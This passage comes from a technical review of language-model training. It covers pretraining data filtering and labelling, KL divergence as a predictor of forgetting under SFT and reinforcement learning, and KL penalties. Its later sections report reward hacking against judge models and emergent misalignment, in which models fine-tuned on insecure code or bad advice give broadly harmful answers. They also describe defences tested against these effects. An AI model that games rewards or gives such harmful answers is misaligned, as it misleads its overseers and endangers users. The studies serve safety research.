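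An average KL from GPT-3 would be a poor test of how training affects African-American English. The dialect makes up about 0.07% of the documents in C4. If it is equally rare in GPT-3's unprompted output, about three of the 4,096 samples would be in that dialect.

Welbl and colleagues prove a related result about filtering a model's output. If the filter accepts at least a share ε of outputs, it can't raise the loss on a document of n tokens by more than −ln(ε)/n per token. With ε at 1% and n at 100, the limit is 0.046 nats per token, and a filter that rejected nearly every mention of female actors would stay within it. They conclude that a large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a small gap isn't evidence of fairness.

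They also found that after strong detoxification, most of the samples that Perspective API still flagged as likely toxic were harmless according to human raters. Of the samples from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". When the misalignment score is already very low, a further improvement may therefore only mean that the model has stopped mentioning gay people. Korbak and colleagues used a different classifier, designed to reduce this kind of bias, but they didn't check its scores against human ratings.

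### Filtering and labelling in larger models

Korbak and colleagues' results come from models with around 100 million parameters, as *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes. Later studies used models with 1.7 to 6.9 billion parameters and mostly measured capability with benchmarks, so they can test whether labelling still works better than filtering at this scale, but not whether the KL rankings hold.

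Filtering training data is now common practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content from a current model's pretraining data and scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that when harmful knowledge was filtered out of the data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the corresponding ability stayed suppressed even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning intended to restore it.

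It is less clear whether filtering improves a model's behavior. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web data. They fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuned them again on ordinary mathematics problems, and then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
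| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents, plus unsafe ones rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The above, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The above, plus explanations of why content is harmful | 20.0% |
| The above, plus a warning token in unsafe text | about 8% |

Training only on safe text made the model less safe, perhaps because the training data had no examples of what it was supposed to refuse. The warning token works like Korbak and colleagues' "bad" label, except that it appears at random points in 5% of each unsafe passage. The token had to be present from the start of training, since about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when Maini and colleagues introduced it only during fine-tuning.

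They found benchmark scores comparable to those of ordinary pretraining and no increase in refusals of harmless requests. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that the released model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice as many as their own models. With different fine-tuning data, the same pretrained model refused only 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded. Much of the excess refusal therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning data rather than the labels.

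Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, used artificial data to test what models lose when too much text is removed. They invented a set of drugs with safe and unsafe effects and trained 135-million-parameter models on text about them. The models were supposed to answer ordinary medical questions but not to name a drug that causes a given harm. Removing only the text that answered harmful questions wasn't enough, because models could work out the answers from text about side effects. Removing all mention of unsafe effects nearly eliminated harmful answers, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Keeping the text about side effects and adding a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each passage gave 75.00% accuracy and far fewer harmful answers than removing only the text that answered harmful questions.

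Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents may avoid some of this loss. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models of many sizes. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities, and filtering became more effective as models grew. This suggests that filtering's high KL in Korbak and colleagues' experiments came partly from discarding whole documents.

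It may also be worth leaving some toxic text in the data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) mixed posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, into clean web text. Models trained on some toxic text were easier to detoxify afterwards, with a better balance between toxicity and general ability. This agrees with Maini and colleagues' result for the safest documents, and with Korbak and colleagues' view that a model should learn from bad text without imitating it.

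Minder and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison of filtering with annotation. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and annotated about 10% of the documents with short comments written from the viewpoint of a well-behaved assistant. The annotated models resisted attacks better than both the ordinary and the filtered model, and they generally kept their capabilities. Those annotated late in pretraining lost a little capability, which may be due to chance. On moral dilemmas involving AI, annotating throughout pretraining beat ordinary pretraining by about 2 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by about 18 in the 3-billion-parameter model. Experiments at Korbak and colleagues' scale could therefore understate what feedback in pretraining can do.

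Developers must choose labels before an expensive training run, so if they label toxicity and later discover that they care about flattery, they have to start again. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the "good" and "bad" tokens with 844 features of the upcoming text, taken from another model's internal activations. A separate part of the network reads the features, so text in the prompt can't overwrite them. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model was easier to steer and harder to attack than a comparable model with only ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, and it stayed just as fluent.

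## Whether divergence on the new task predicts forgetting on others

Guaranteeing that a model won't forget its old tasks requires knowing the KL divergence on prompts from those tasks. Developers rarely know it, because a language model has too many old tasks to list, but they can easily measure divergence on the prompts they are training on. In 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues reported that divergence on the training prompts predicts forgetting on unrelated tasks, whatever the training method. Later studies have confirmed part of that result and cast doubt on the rest.

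### Reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues trained the open model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some with SFT and some with GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT examples were correct answers written by the stronger models DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They measured forgetting as the fall in performance on six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

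Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left scores on the six benchmarks almost unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing ability elsewhere, and in mathematics even small gains came with sharp losses. The two methods differed in the same way when a robot-control model was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. Using a larger model didn't help much. Models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost substantial general ability when SFT brought them to high accuracy on chemistry.

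In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. One of their tasks was Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT raised the Countdown accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average accuracy on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points and average accuracy on the other tasks by 0.5. On instruction following, SFT produced a larger gain than GRPO (25.2 points against 18.4), but average accuracy on other tasks fell by 27.8 points with SFT and 3.4 with GRPO.

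Some of these losses could be superficial, since a model might fail a benchmark it could still solve because it has picked up another model's answer format. To check this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models internally represent random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means the same paragraphs remain close to one another, the reinforcement-learning model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, though their accuracy on the new task was similar. SFT therefore seems to have changed more than the model's answer format.

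### Testing divergence as a predictor

Comparing predictors takes too many training runs to be practical with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image task. A network sees a handwritten digit and names a digit, and the answer counts as correct if both are even or both are odd. Many different answer patterns are therefore fully accurate, just as many different texts can answer a question well. The researchers first trained the network on 500 digits and 500 pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and recorded how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Each training method produced about 500 results, including those from versions of the network saved partway through training.

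For each candidate predictor they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Change measured | R² |
| --- | --- |
| Forward KL on the digits | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the digits | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the digits | 0.80 |
| Squared-distance measure of output change | 0.56 |
| Change in the parameters (best of three measures) | 0.58 |
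| Change in internal activations (better of two measures) | 0.55 |

Both directions of KL did well, and the gap between them is small. One of the parameter measures reached only 0.58, even though it weighted each parameter by its importance for the clothing task and so used information about the old task that KL doesn't use. Total variation did worse than KL here, although it did better in the study of compressed models described earlier. That study measured divergence and predicted changed tokens on the same text, which is a different problem from predicting losses on another task.

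The toy task may make the relation look tighter than it usually is. The network uses the same ten outputs for digits and clothing, so pushing it towards one output on digits could directly disturb its answers about clothing. In the language models, the curve's R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to measurement noise and point out that the errors average zero. But the errors average zero in any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term, so this doesn't rule out other causes.

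### Choosing the training labels to minimise divergence

A good fit doesn't show that reducing divergence would reduce forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether it would by running SFT on the digit task with different sets of labels, all correct. One set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. A third, called the oracle, drew its labels from the accurate distribution closest to the original network's.

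Suppose the original network, shown an even digit, gives each of the five even answers a probability of 0.18 and each odd answer 0.02. A network trained on the oracle labels gives each even answer 0.20, and its reverse KL from the original is 0.11 nats. The divergence is 1.02 nats for a network that splits the probability equally between 0 and 4, and 1.71 for one that always answers 0. All three networks are equally accurate, but the last two have learned a preference among correct answers that the task didn't require.

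SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did and gave the best trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. The two arbitrary sets of labels gave different trade-offs, but forgetting plotted against KL followed the same curve. In this task, forgetting depended on the distribution the network ended up with, and the algorithm mattered only because it affected that distribution.

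### What happened in other language models

Chen and colleagues measured forward KL from the starting model on 100 examples of the new task and compared it with the average drop in accuracy on other tasks. They report these figures for their two smallest models. "Own answers" means SFT on correct answers the model wrote before training, and "70B answers" means SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Each cell gives the KL, then the drop in percentage points.

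| Model and new task | SFT, own answers | SFT, 70B answers | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
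| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, which Chen and colleagues call moderate and which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit. Much of the weakness comes from pooling the tasks, because KL values are far larger on Countdown than on the others. Llama's GRPO model had a KL of 70.6 on Countdown and forgot nothing, while Qwen had a KL of only 3.0 on knowledge questions and lost 14 points. Within each task, the same figures give correlations of about 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both knowledge and Countdown. A developer therefore can't assume that a KL level that is safe on one task is safe on another, but KL may still be useful for comparing models trained on the same task.

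Even within a task, most of the correlation comes from the gap between GRPO and SFT. In every row, GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest drop. Of the two SFT models, the one with the lower KL had the smaller drop in only two of the six rows.

In the "own answers" column, SFT on a model's own correct answers moved the models far from the base model and caused a lot of forgetting, even though its target is nearly the same as that of the oracle labels, the conditioned base model described earlier. The models trained on at most five answers per prompt and saw them twice, so they may have learned those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. A smaller learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task. The result is compatible with a link between divergence and forgetting, but it suggests that choosing the right target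 isn't enough to keep divergence low.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested whether divergence predicts forgetting when models learn new facts from documents. They used two collections, one of 5,000 invented news-style passages and one of about 3,200 biomedical documents. For two models, they measured the correlation between the average KL per token on the training documents and forgetting on tests of instruction following and mathematics.

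| Model | Documents | Correlation with forgetting, instructions | Correlation with forgetting, mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative value means that the models with higher KL forgot less, the opposite of what Shenfeld and colleagues found. But each correlation comes from only six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the eight does. The study is therefore only weak evidence against the prediction, and its positive correlations offer equally weak support.

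None of these models was trained with reinforcement learning, because raw documents don't supply a reward. This may be why the correlations were erratic. In Chen and colleagues' figures too, KL separated reinforcement learning from SFT very well but ranked the SFT models poorly.

### Why on-policy training moves a model less

GRPO differs from SFT in two main ways. It trains on text from the current model, and it lowers the probability of wrong answers as well as raising that of right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences by comparing four objectives on the chemistry task.

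| | Learns from wrong answers too | Learns only from right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers from the current model | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Answers from other models | SimPO | SFT |

1–0 Reinforce gives correct answers a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, so it amounts to SFT on the current model's correct answers. It behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, which compares right and wrong answers from a fixed collection, behaved much like SFT. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, the two on-policy methods, reached the same accuracy as the other two with much less KL. Whether the training text came from the current model mattered more than whether the model learned from wrong answers.

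Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Removing the KL penalty left the trade-off between learning and forgetting about the same, except in Llama models trained on instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't adjust each answer's reward based on the rewards of other answers. Models trained with it usually learned less than those trained with GRPO, but they also forgot little.

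The training text doesn't have to come from the model's latest version. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on correct answers that the model generated at the start of each pass through the data, which takes less compute than generating new answers for every update. Given enough passes, this matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

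Shenfeld and colleagues explain the smaller movement with a theorem. They describe reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward as two repeated steps: discard the failures from the current model's distribution, then fit the model to what remains. The process converges to the model with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point among all models that always succeed. The proof assumes that:

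- there are finitely many possible answers, and each gets a reward of 0 or 1
- the models available to training form an exponential family, a class with a convenient geometry that neural networks generally lack
- every model in the family gives every answer some probability
- at least one model in the family always succeeds
- each fitting step is exact, or the errors over all steps add up to a finite amount.

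Two of these assumptions conflict if taken literally, because a model that gives every answer some probability will sometimes give a wrong one. The result can therefore describe only a limit that training approaches. The last assumption is also strong, since real training takes one small step on each batch instead of completing the fit.

Suppose a model has one adjustable score per answer and gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 to two correct answers, A and B, and 0.4 to a wrong one. Of the models that are always right, the one closest to the original keeps A twice as likely as B. But a policy-gradient step, the basic update in reinforcement learning, raises A's score by twice as much as B's, so A becomes more than twice as likely as B, and the ratio keeps growing with further steps. The theorem is therefore better read as an argument that on-policy training tends to stay close to the original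 model than as a proof that it finds the closest solution. It also concerns reverse KL, whereas the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was forward KL.

### On-policy training that forgets

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, studied on-policy self-distillation, in which the model generates the training text but doesn't stay close to its starting point. A copy of the model acts as the teacher and receives extra information, such as a worked solution. The student writes an answer without that information, then learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. This feedback is far more detailed than GRPO's single reward for a whole answer.

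They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. Self-distillation quickly raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. After all four stages, the self-distilled model's accuracy on the competition had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. A version whose teacher was continually updated with the student's changes collapsed after the third stage. The model trained with GRPO ended with higher scores than the original model in every category.

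Wang and colleagues' explanation extends the earlier split of divergence into a necessary part and an excess. For any success rate, some model reaches it with the smallest possible reverse KL. The reverse KL of self-distillation's target is that minimum plus the target's divergence from this closest model. The second term is the excess, and it is zero only if the teacher's probabilities match the closest model's at every token. That is unlikely for a teacher that has seen a particular solution, because it will favour that solution's method and formatting even when other answers are just as good. Wang and colleagues infer from the link between KL and forgetting that the excess causes more forgetting. Their experiments are consistent with this, but they measured drift in the models' parameters and the content of their responses, rather than in KL.

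Models trained with GRPO also forget when the tasks are harder for the original model. Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies used old or narrow datasets, which the model may have partly learned before the experiment. They chose five recent tasks that combine images and text, including medical questions, navigation, puzzles and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them in sequence. The table compares average accuracy on each task just after training on it with accuracy at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a method related to GRPO that usually has no KL penalty.

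| Method | After learning each task | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GRPO lost 11 points, about half as much as SFT but still a substantial loss. The average of 11 general benchmark scores fell from 59.5% to 53.1% after GRPO and to 44.9% after SFT. The KL penalty, which applied only to prompts from the current task, reduced forgetting in this model. In the 2-billion-parameter version, it slowed learning so much that the final average was lower with the penalty (42.3%) than without it (44.3%).

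CPO, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, records which parameters changed most during each earlier task and penalises further changes to them, rather than penalising KL on the new task. It caused much less forgetting than GSPO, and its average KL on prompts from the earlier tasks was also much lower. This agrees with their theoretical argument that divergence on the old tasks is the quantity to control.

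These results don't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, who claimed that measured KL predicts forgetting and used no KL penalty in their reinforcement-learning runs on language models. But they show that those runs caused little forgetting partly because of the tasks. If a model already answers each question correctly 90% of the time, removing the errors takes a KL divergence of at least 0.11 nats per answer. If it answers correctly only 5% of the time, removing them takes at least 3 nats, so even ideal on-policy training would have to move the model much further.

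### A two-part model of forgetting

Two studies use a simplified mathematical setting to examine why SFT and reinforcement learning differ. They treat the model as a mixture of an old behaviour, with weight β, and a new one, with weight 1 − β. They consider divergence from a target distribution rather than from the model before training. SFT minimises the forward KL from its target, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL from its target.

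Chen and colleagues simulated forward KL, the SFT objective, and reverse KL with bell curves, and found that which one causes less forgetting depends on whether the model has a single curve or a separate one for each behaviour. SFT is usually expected to cause less, because forward KL penalises a model for missing anything the target contains. This held when the model was a single curve that had to move from the old behaviour to the new. When it reached a given level of the new behaviour, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had a separate curve for each behaviour, which is probably more like a language model, training with reverse KL moved the new curve and left the old one largely unchanged, while training with forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new target was further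 from where the model started.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the simulation into theorems. The simplest case is one in which the two behaviours never produce the same output. If SFT trains only on new data, its objective is

KL(new data‖model) = ln( 1/(1 − β) ) + KL(new data‖new part of the model)

The first term is 1.39 nats when β is 0.75, 0.69 when β is 0.5, and zero when β is zero. Training can therefore always improve the objective by shrinking the old behaviour, even if the model already produces both behaviours perfectly. The minimum is at β = 0, where the old behaviour is gone.

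For reinforcement learning, they assume a target in which the old behaviour has a share α. The reverse KL then includes the term

β · ln(β/α) + (1 − β) · ln( (1 − β)/(1 − α) )

This is smallest when β equals α, so the model keeps the old behaviour. If the two behaviours overlap slightly, updates can disturb an old behaviour that is already correct, but the disturbance provably shrinks exponentially as the behaviours move apart.

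The comparison favours reinforcement learning because it assumes that only the reinforcement-learning target contains the old behaviour. If a share λ of the SFT data comes from the old behaviour, SFT also keeps it, with β = λ. Whether the training target contains the old behaviour therefore matters at least as much as the direction of the KL. The theorem's target also corresponds to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues saw little forgetting without one.

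This setting also leaves out prompts. A real model receives a prompt to translate a sentence or solve an equation, so making equations more likely after one prompt needn't make translations less likely after another. When translation does get worse, the cause is probably the parameters the two tasks share, which the mixture doesn't represent.

### The skills that fine-tuning removes

KL on the new task is a single number, so it can't show which abilities will suffer. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, the losses were mostly in instruction following, mathematics and programming. These skills had also improved most in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 27.4% on hard mathematics problems after pretraining and 49.9% after post-training. Fine-tuning on the invented news lowered its score to 24.5%.

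Across seven tests, the gain from post-training correlated with the later loss from fine-tuning on the news at 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth, Qwen3-8B. The gain and the loss are both calculated from the same post-trained score, so errors in that score inflate the correlation, though errors alone could hardly explain a loss of 25 points. In Qwen3-8B, post-training had lowered the score on a set of reasoning tasks from 56.5% to 47.4%, and fine-tuning on the news raised it to 53.9%. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained state. One exception is Qwen3-8B's score on a test of general knowledge, which fell during post-training and fell further after fine-tuning on the news.

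The post-trained version of a model is a better reference than the pretrained version for measuring what further training removes. As a model loses its post-training, its KL from the post-trained version rises, but its KL from the pretrained version could fall even as the model gets worse at mathematics and at following instructions.

Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested fine-tuning with a KL penalty on divergence from the post-trained model. The skill columns below are averages of their scores on instruction following, mathematics and programming for models trained on the news passages.

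| Model | Skills before | Skills after, no penalty | Skills after, with penalty | New facts, no penalty | New facts, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.3 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 44.6 | 37.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.7 | 53.3 | 57.5 | 40.9 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.1 | 73.9 | 76.0 | 35.4 | 30.8 |

In the smallest model, the penalty prevented most of the loss but also reduced how much the model learned. It helped somewhat in the other two Qwen models and not at all in Llama. Results also varied with the documents. On the biomedical collection, the penalty helped Qwen 2.5 7B, didn't help the 3B model and made Llama worse on all three skills. The researchers tried only one penalty strength, and they chose the learning rate that taught the most new facts, which probably made forgetting worse. With a lower learning rate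 and no penalty, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 45.2% on mathematics instead of 24.5%, while its score on new facts fell only from 40.9% to 36.3%.

Their own method makes KL the main objective. A frozen copy of the model predicts the next sentence of a document from the text before it. The model in training gets that sentence without the earlier text and learns to match the predictions, so it has to absorb what the earlier text contained. Qwen 2.5 7B trained this way scored 44.2% on the new facts and 44.3% on mathematics. It learned more than ordinary fine-tuning did at either learning rate, and forgot roughly as much as fine-tuning did at the lower rate.

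Wang and colleagues studied which tasks suffer by measuring how similar each benchmark's text was to the training text. After self-distillation, very similar and very different tasks mostly improved, and the largest losses were on tasks in between. Training on mathematics lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 62.9% to 58.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such tasks are close enough for the training to affect them but too different to benefit. A developer who tests only unrelated skills could therefore miss the damage.

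### From teaching skills to suppressing output

All these experiments teach a model something, such as how to solve equations, use tools or recall new facts. None trains a model to stop producing toxic text or personal data, so applying their results to suppression is an inference.

There is a reasonable case that divergence also predicts forgetting when undesired output is trained away. The explanation is that training can teach arbitrary preferences among correct answers, which doesn't depend on why the developer is training the model. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of refusals teaches their wording along with the decision to refuse, much as the digit network learned to answer 0 when any even digit would have been correct. If the model writes its own replies and the reward marks any harmless one as acceptable, the reward doesn't favour a particular phrasing. But this works only if the model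 sometimes produces an acceptable reply. When it almost never does, on-policy training gives it little to learn from, and even the closest acceptable model has a large KL divergence from the original.

Forward KL may predict forgetting less reliably when a model is trained to suppress unwanted output, because it keeps rising as that output becomes rarer, even if the relative probabilities of all other replies stay the same. We don't know whether this increase leads to forgetting. Comparing models that produce unwanted output at the same rate would largely avoid the problem. Shenfeld and colleagues made a similar comparison, using models with the same accuracy on the new task.

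The results also offer little support for Korbak and colleagues' measure of capability. That measure was the forward KL from GPT-3 on general text, whereas the studies here measured divergence from the model's own starting point on the new task's text or prompts. A model could score well on one measure and badly on the other. To test the prediction for suppression, researchers would need to reduce the same unwanted behaviour by the same amount with several training methods, measure each model's KL on the training prompts, and check whether it predicts the losses on other tasks.

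## KL penalties used to limit the side effects of fine-tuning

If forgetting comes from moving too far from the base model, a developer can try to use a KL penalty during training to limit that movement. The penalty is easy to add, but it limits wanted changes as well as unwanted ones.

### What the coefficient does

In reinforcement learning, the penalised objective is

average reward − λ · KL(tuned‖reference)

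The coefficient λ, which many papers write as β, sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence from the base model. At λ = 0.1, moving the model another 2 nats improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.2. At λ = 0, the objective does not depend on the base model, which *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns can lead to catastrophic forgetting.

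Suppose a base model fails half the time, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The best model under this objective multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/λ). It still fails 27% of the time at λ = 1, but only about once in 22,000 attempts at λ = 0.1. Lowering λ further hardly changes the failure rate, but as long as λ is positive, the best model gives passing answers in the same proportions as the base model. At λ = 0, a model that gives only one memorised passing answer per task scores just as well as one that keeps those proportions. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so a very small λ may have little effect in practice.

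KL coefficients from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the reward and on how the code combines the divergence across tokens. Some versions of GRPO average the penalty over an answer's tokens, which for a 1,000-token answer makes it a thousandth of the summed penalty.

The coefficient can also change during training. Lambert describes in *Lecture 10* how the first researchers to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models chose a target KL and let a controller adjust λ. The controller changed λ by at most 2% at a time, raising it when the measured KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same KL, which made them easier to compare. Developers now mostly use a small fixed coefficient or none.

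*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of loosening the penalty. One periodically replaces the reference with the current model. The other keeps the original reference but divides λ by 2 in the second round, by 3 in the third, and so on. If every round reached its optimum, both methods would produce the same model, because multiplying an output's probability by e^(reward/λ) twice is the same as multiplying it once by e^(2·reward/λ). In practice, replacing the reference worked better, although the shrinking penalty also beat a fixed one. The paper attributes this to the fresh reference keeping the model close to outputs on which the reward model has been working well.

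### Why a penalty can't tell wanted from unwanted change

The penalty depends only on probabilities. In the earlier yes/no example, learning the right answer and learning the wrong one both gave a reverse KL of 0.37 nats, so both would receive the same penalty. Only the reward or the training examples can distinguish them.

The penalty also grows with the amount of text that changes, whatever its importance. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates the passages a model writes from its decisions about what to do next, and shows that the penalty on a passage grows with its length while the penalty on a decision doesn't. Suppose training raises a model's chance of agreeing to a dangerous request from 1% to 50%, without changing how it words either reply. The reverse KL is 1.6 nats. A harmless shift in style that adds 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token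 answer, so the penalty for the new style is about three times as large as the penalty for the new willingness to help with dangerous requests.

When the reward is flawed, a KL penalty can slow the damage but can't steer training toward better outputs. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had an effect like stopping training early. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B, trained to score well with a 14-billion-parameter judge model. At every penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1, evaluation with a stronger judge showed about as much reward hacking (high scores without the quality they are supposed to reflect) as without a penalty.

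A penalty did reduce the harm in two other cases. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own confidence, which made them increasingly certain and their output less varied. A KL coefficient of 0.005 slowed this collapse. In *Where to Look* (2026), reinforcement learning made a model worse at moving to a target viewpoint. Its success rate fell from 24.8% to 9.4% with a coefficient of 0.01, but only to 15.0% with a stronger penalty of 0.05.

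### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Such a model might suggest self-harm when asked an everyday lifestyle question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the more familiar weakening of safety training, in which a model refuses fewer harmful requests.

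One partial explanation is that the model forgets what it learned in alignment training. A KL penalty would then be a natural remedy, since it pulls the model back towards its aligned starting point.

Measurements of emergent misalignment depend on the method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured amount changes substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same outputs, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. When lengths were evened out, the models could become misaligned again.

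### Testing the penalty on four narrow datasets

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for defences that a company could build into a service that lets customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each training set had 5,400 examples. They used SFT and minimised

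prediction loss on the examples + λ · KL between the tuned and original models

with λ = 0.1. They computed the KL from the two models' next-token distributions on the training examples. Because neither model wrote that text, the result is not the forward or reverse KL of whole answers.

The test for broad misalignment consisted of 24 open-ended questions, eight questions in three formats each. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The same scoring measured the narrow behaviour on 30 held-out questions from each dataset. That behaviour is bad in itself, but it stands in for whatever a customer wants to teach the model, so a good defence should leave it intact.

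The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. "Safety data" means mixing in 5% of specially selected examples, a method described below.

| Training data | Broad, no defence | Broad, KL penalty | Broad, safety data | Narrow, no defence | Narrow, KL penalty | Narrow, safety data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.80 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 0.79 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 21.73 |
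| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 52.35 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.26 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 18.23 |

The penalty cut broad misalignment by 90% to 92% on every dataset, but it also cut the narrow behaviour by 31% to 62%. The penalised models also gave fewer incoherent answers to the general questions, at most 2.3%, compared with 11% to 23% without a defence and 11% to 15% with the safety data.

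Each figure comes from a single run. Kaczér and colleagues report a second result for the penalty on legal data, with 2.96% broad misalignment and 9.20% narrow behaviour, which suggests that small differences in the table could be noise. The large reductions are more reliable because they appear on all four datasets. They also appear in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, where the penalty cut broad misalignment by at least 86% and the narrow behaviour by 41% to 76%.

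### How the best coefficient varies

Kaczér and colleagues also varied λ. These results are for code and legal advice, again from single runs.

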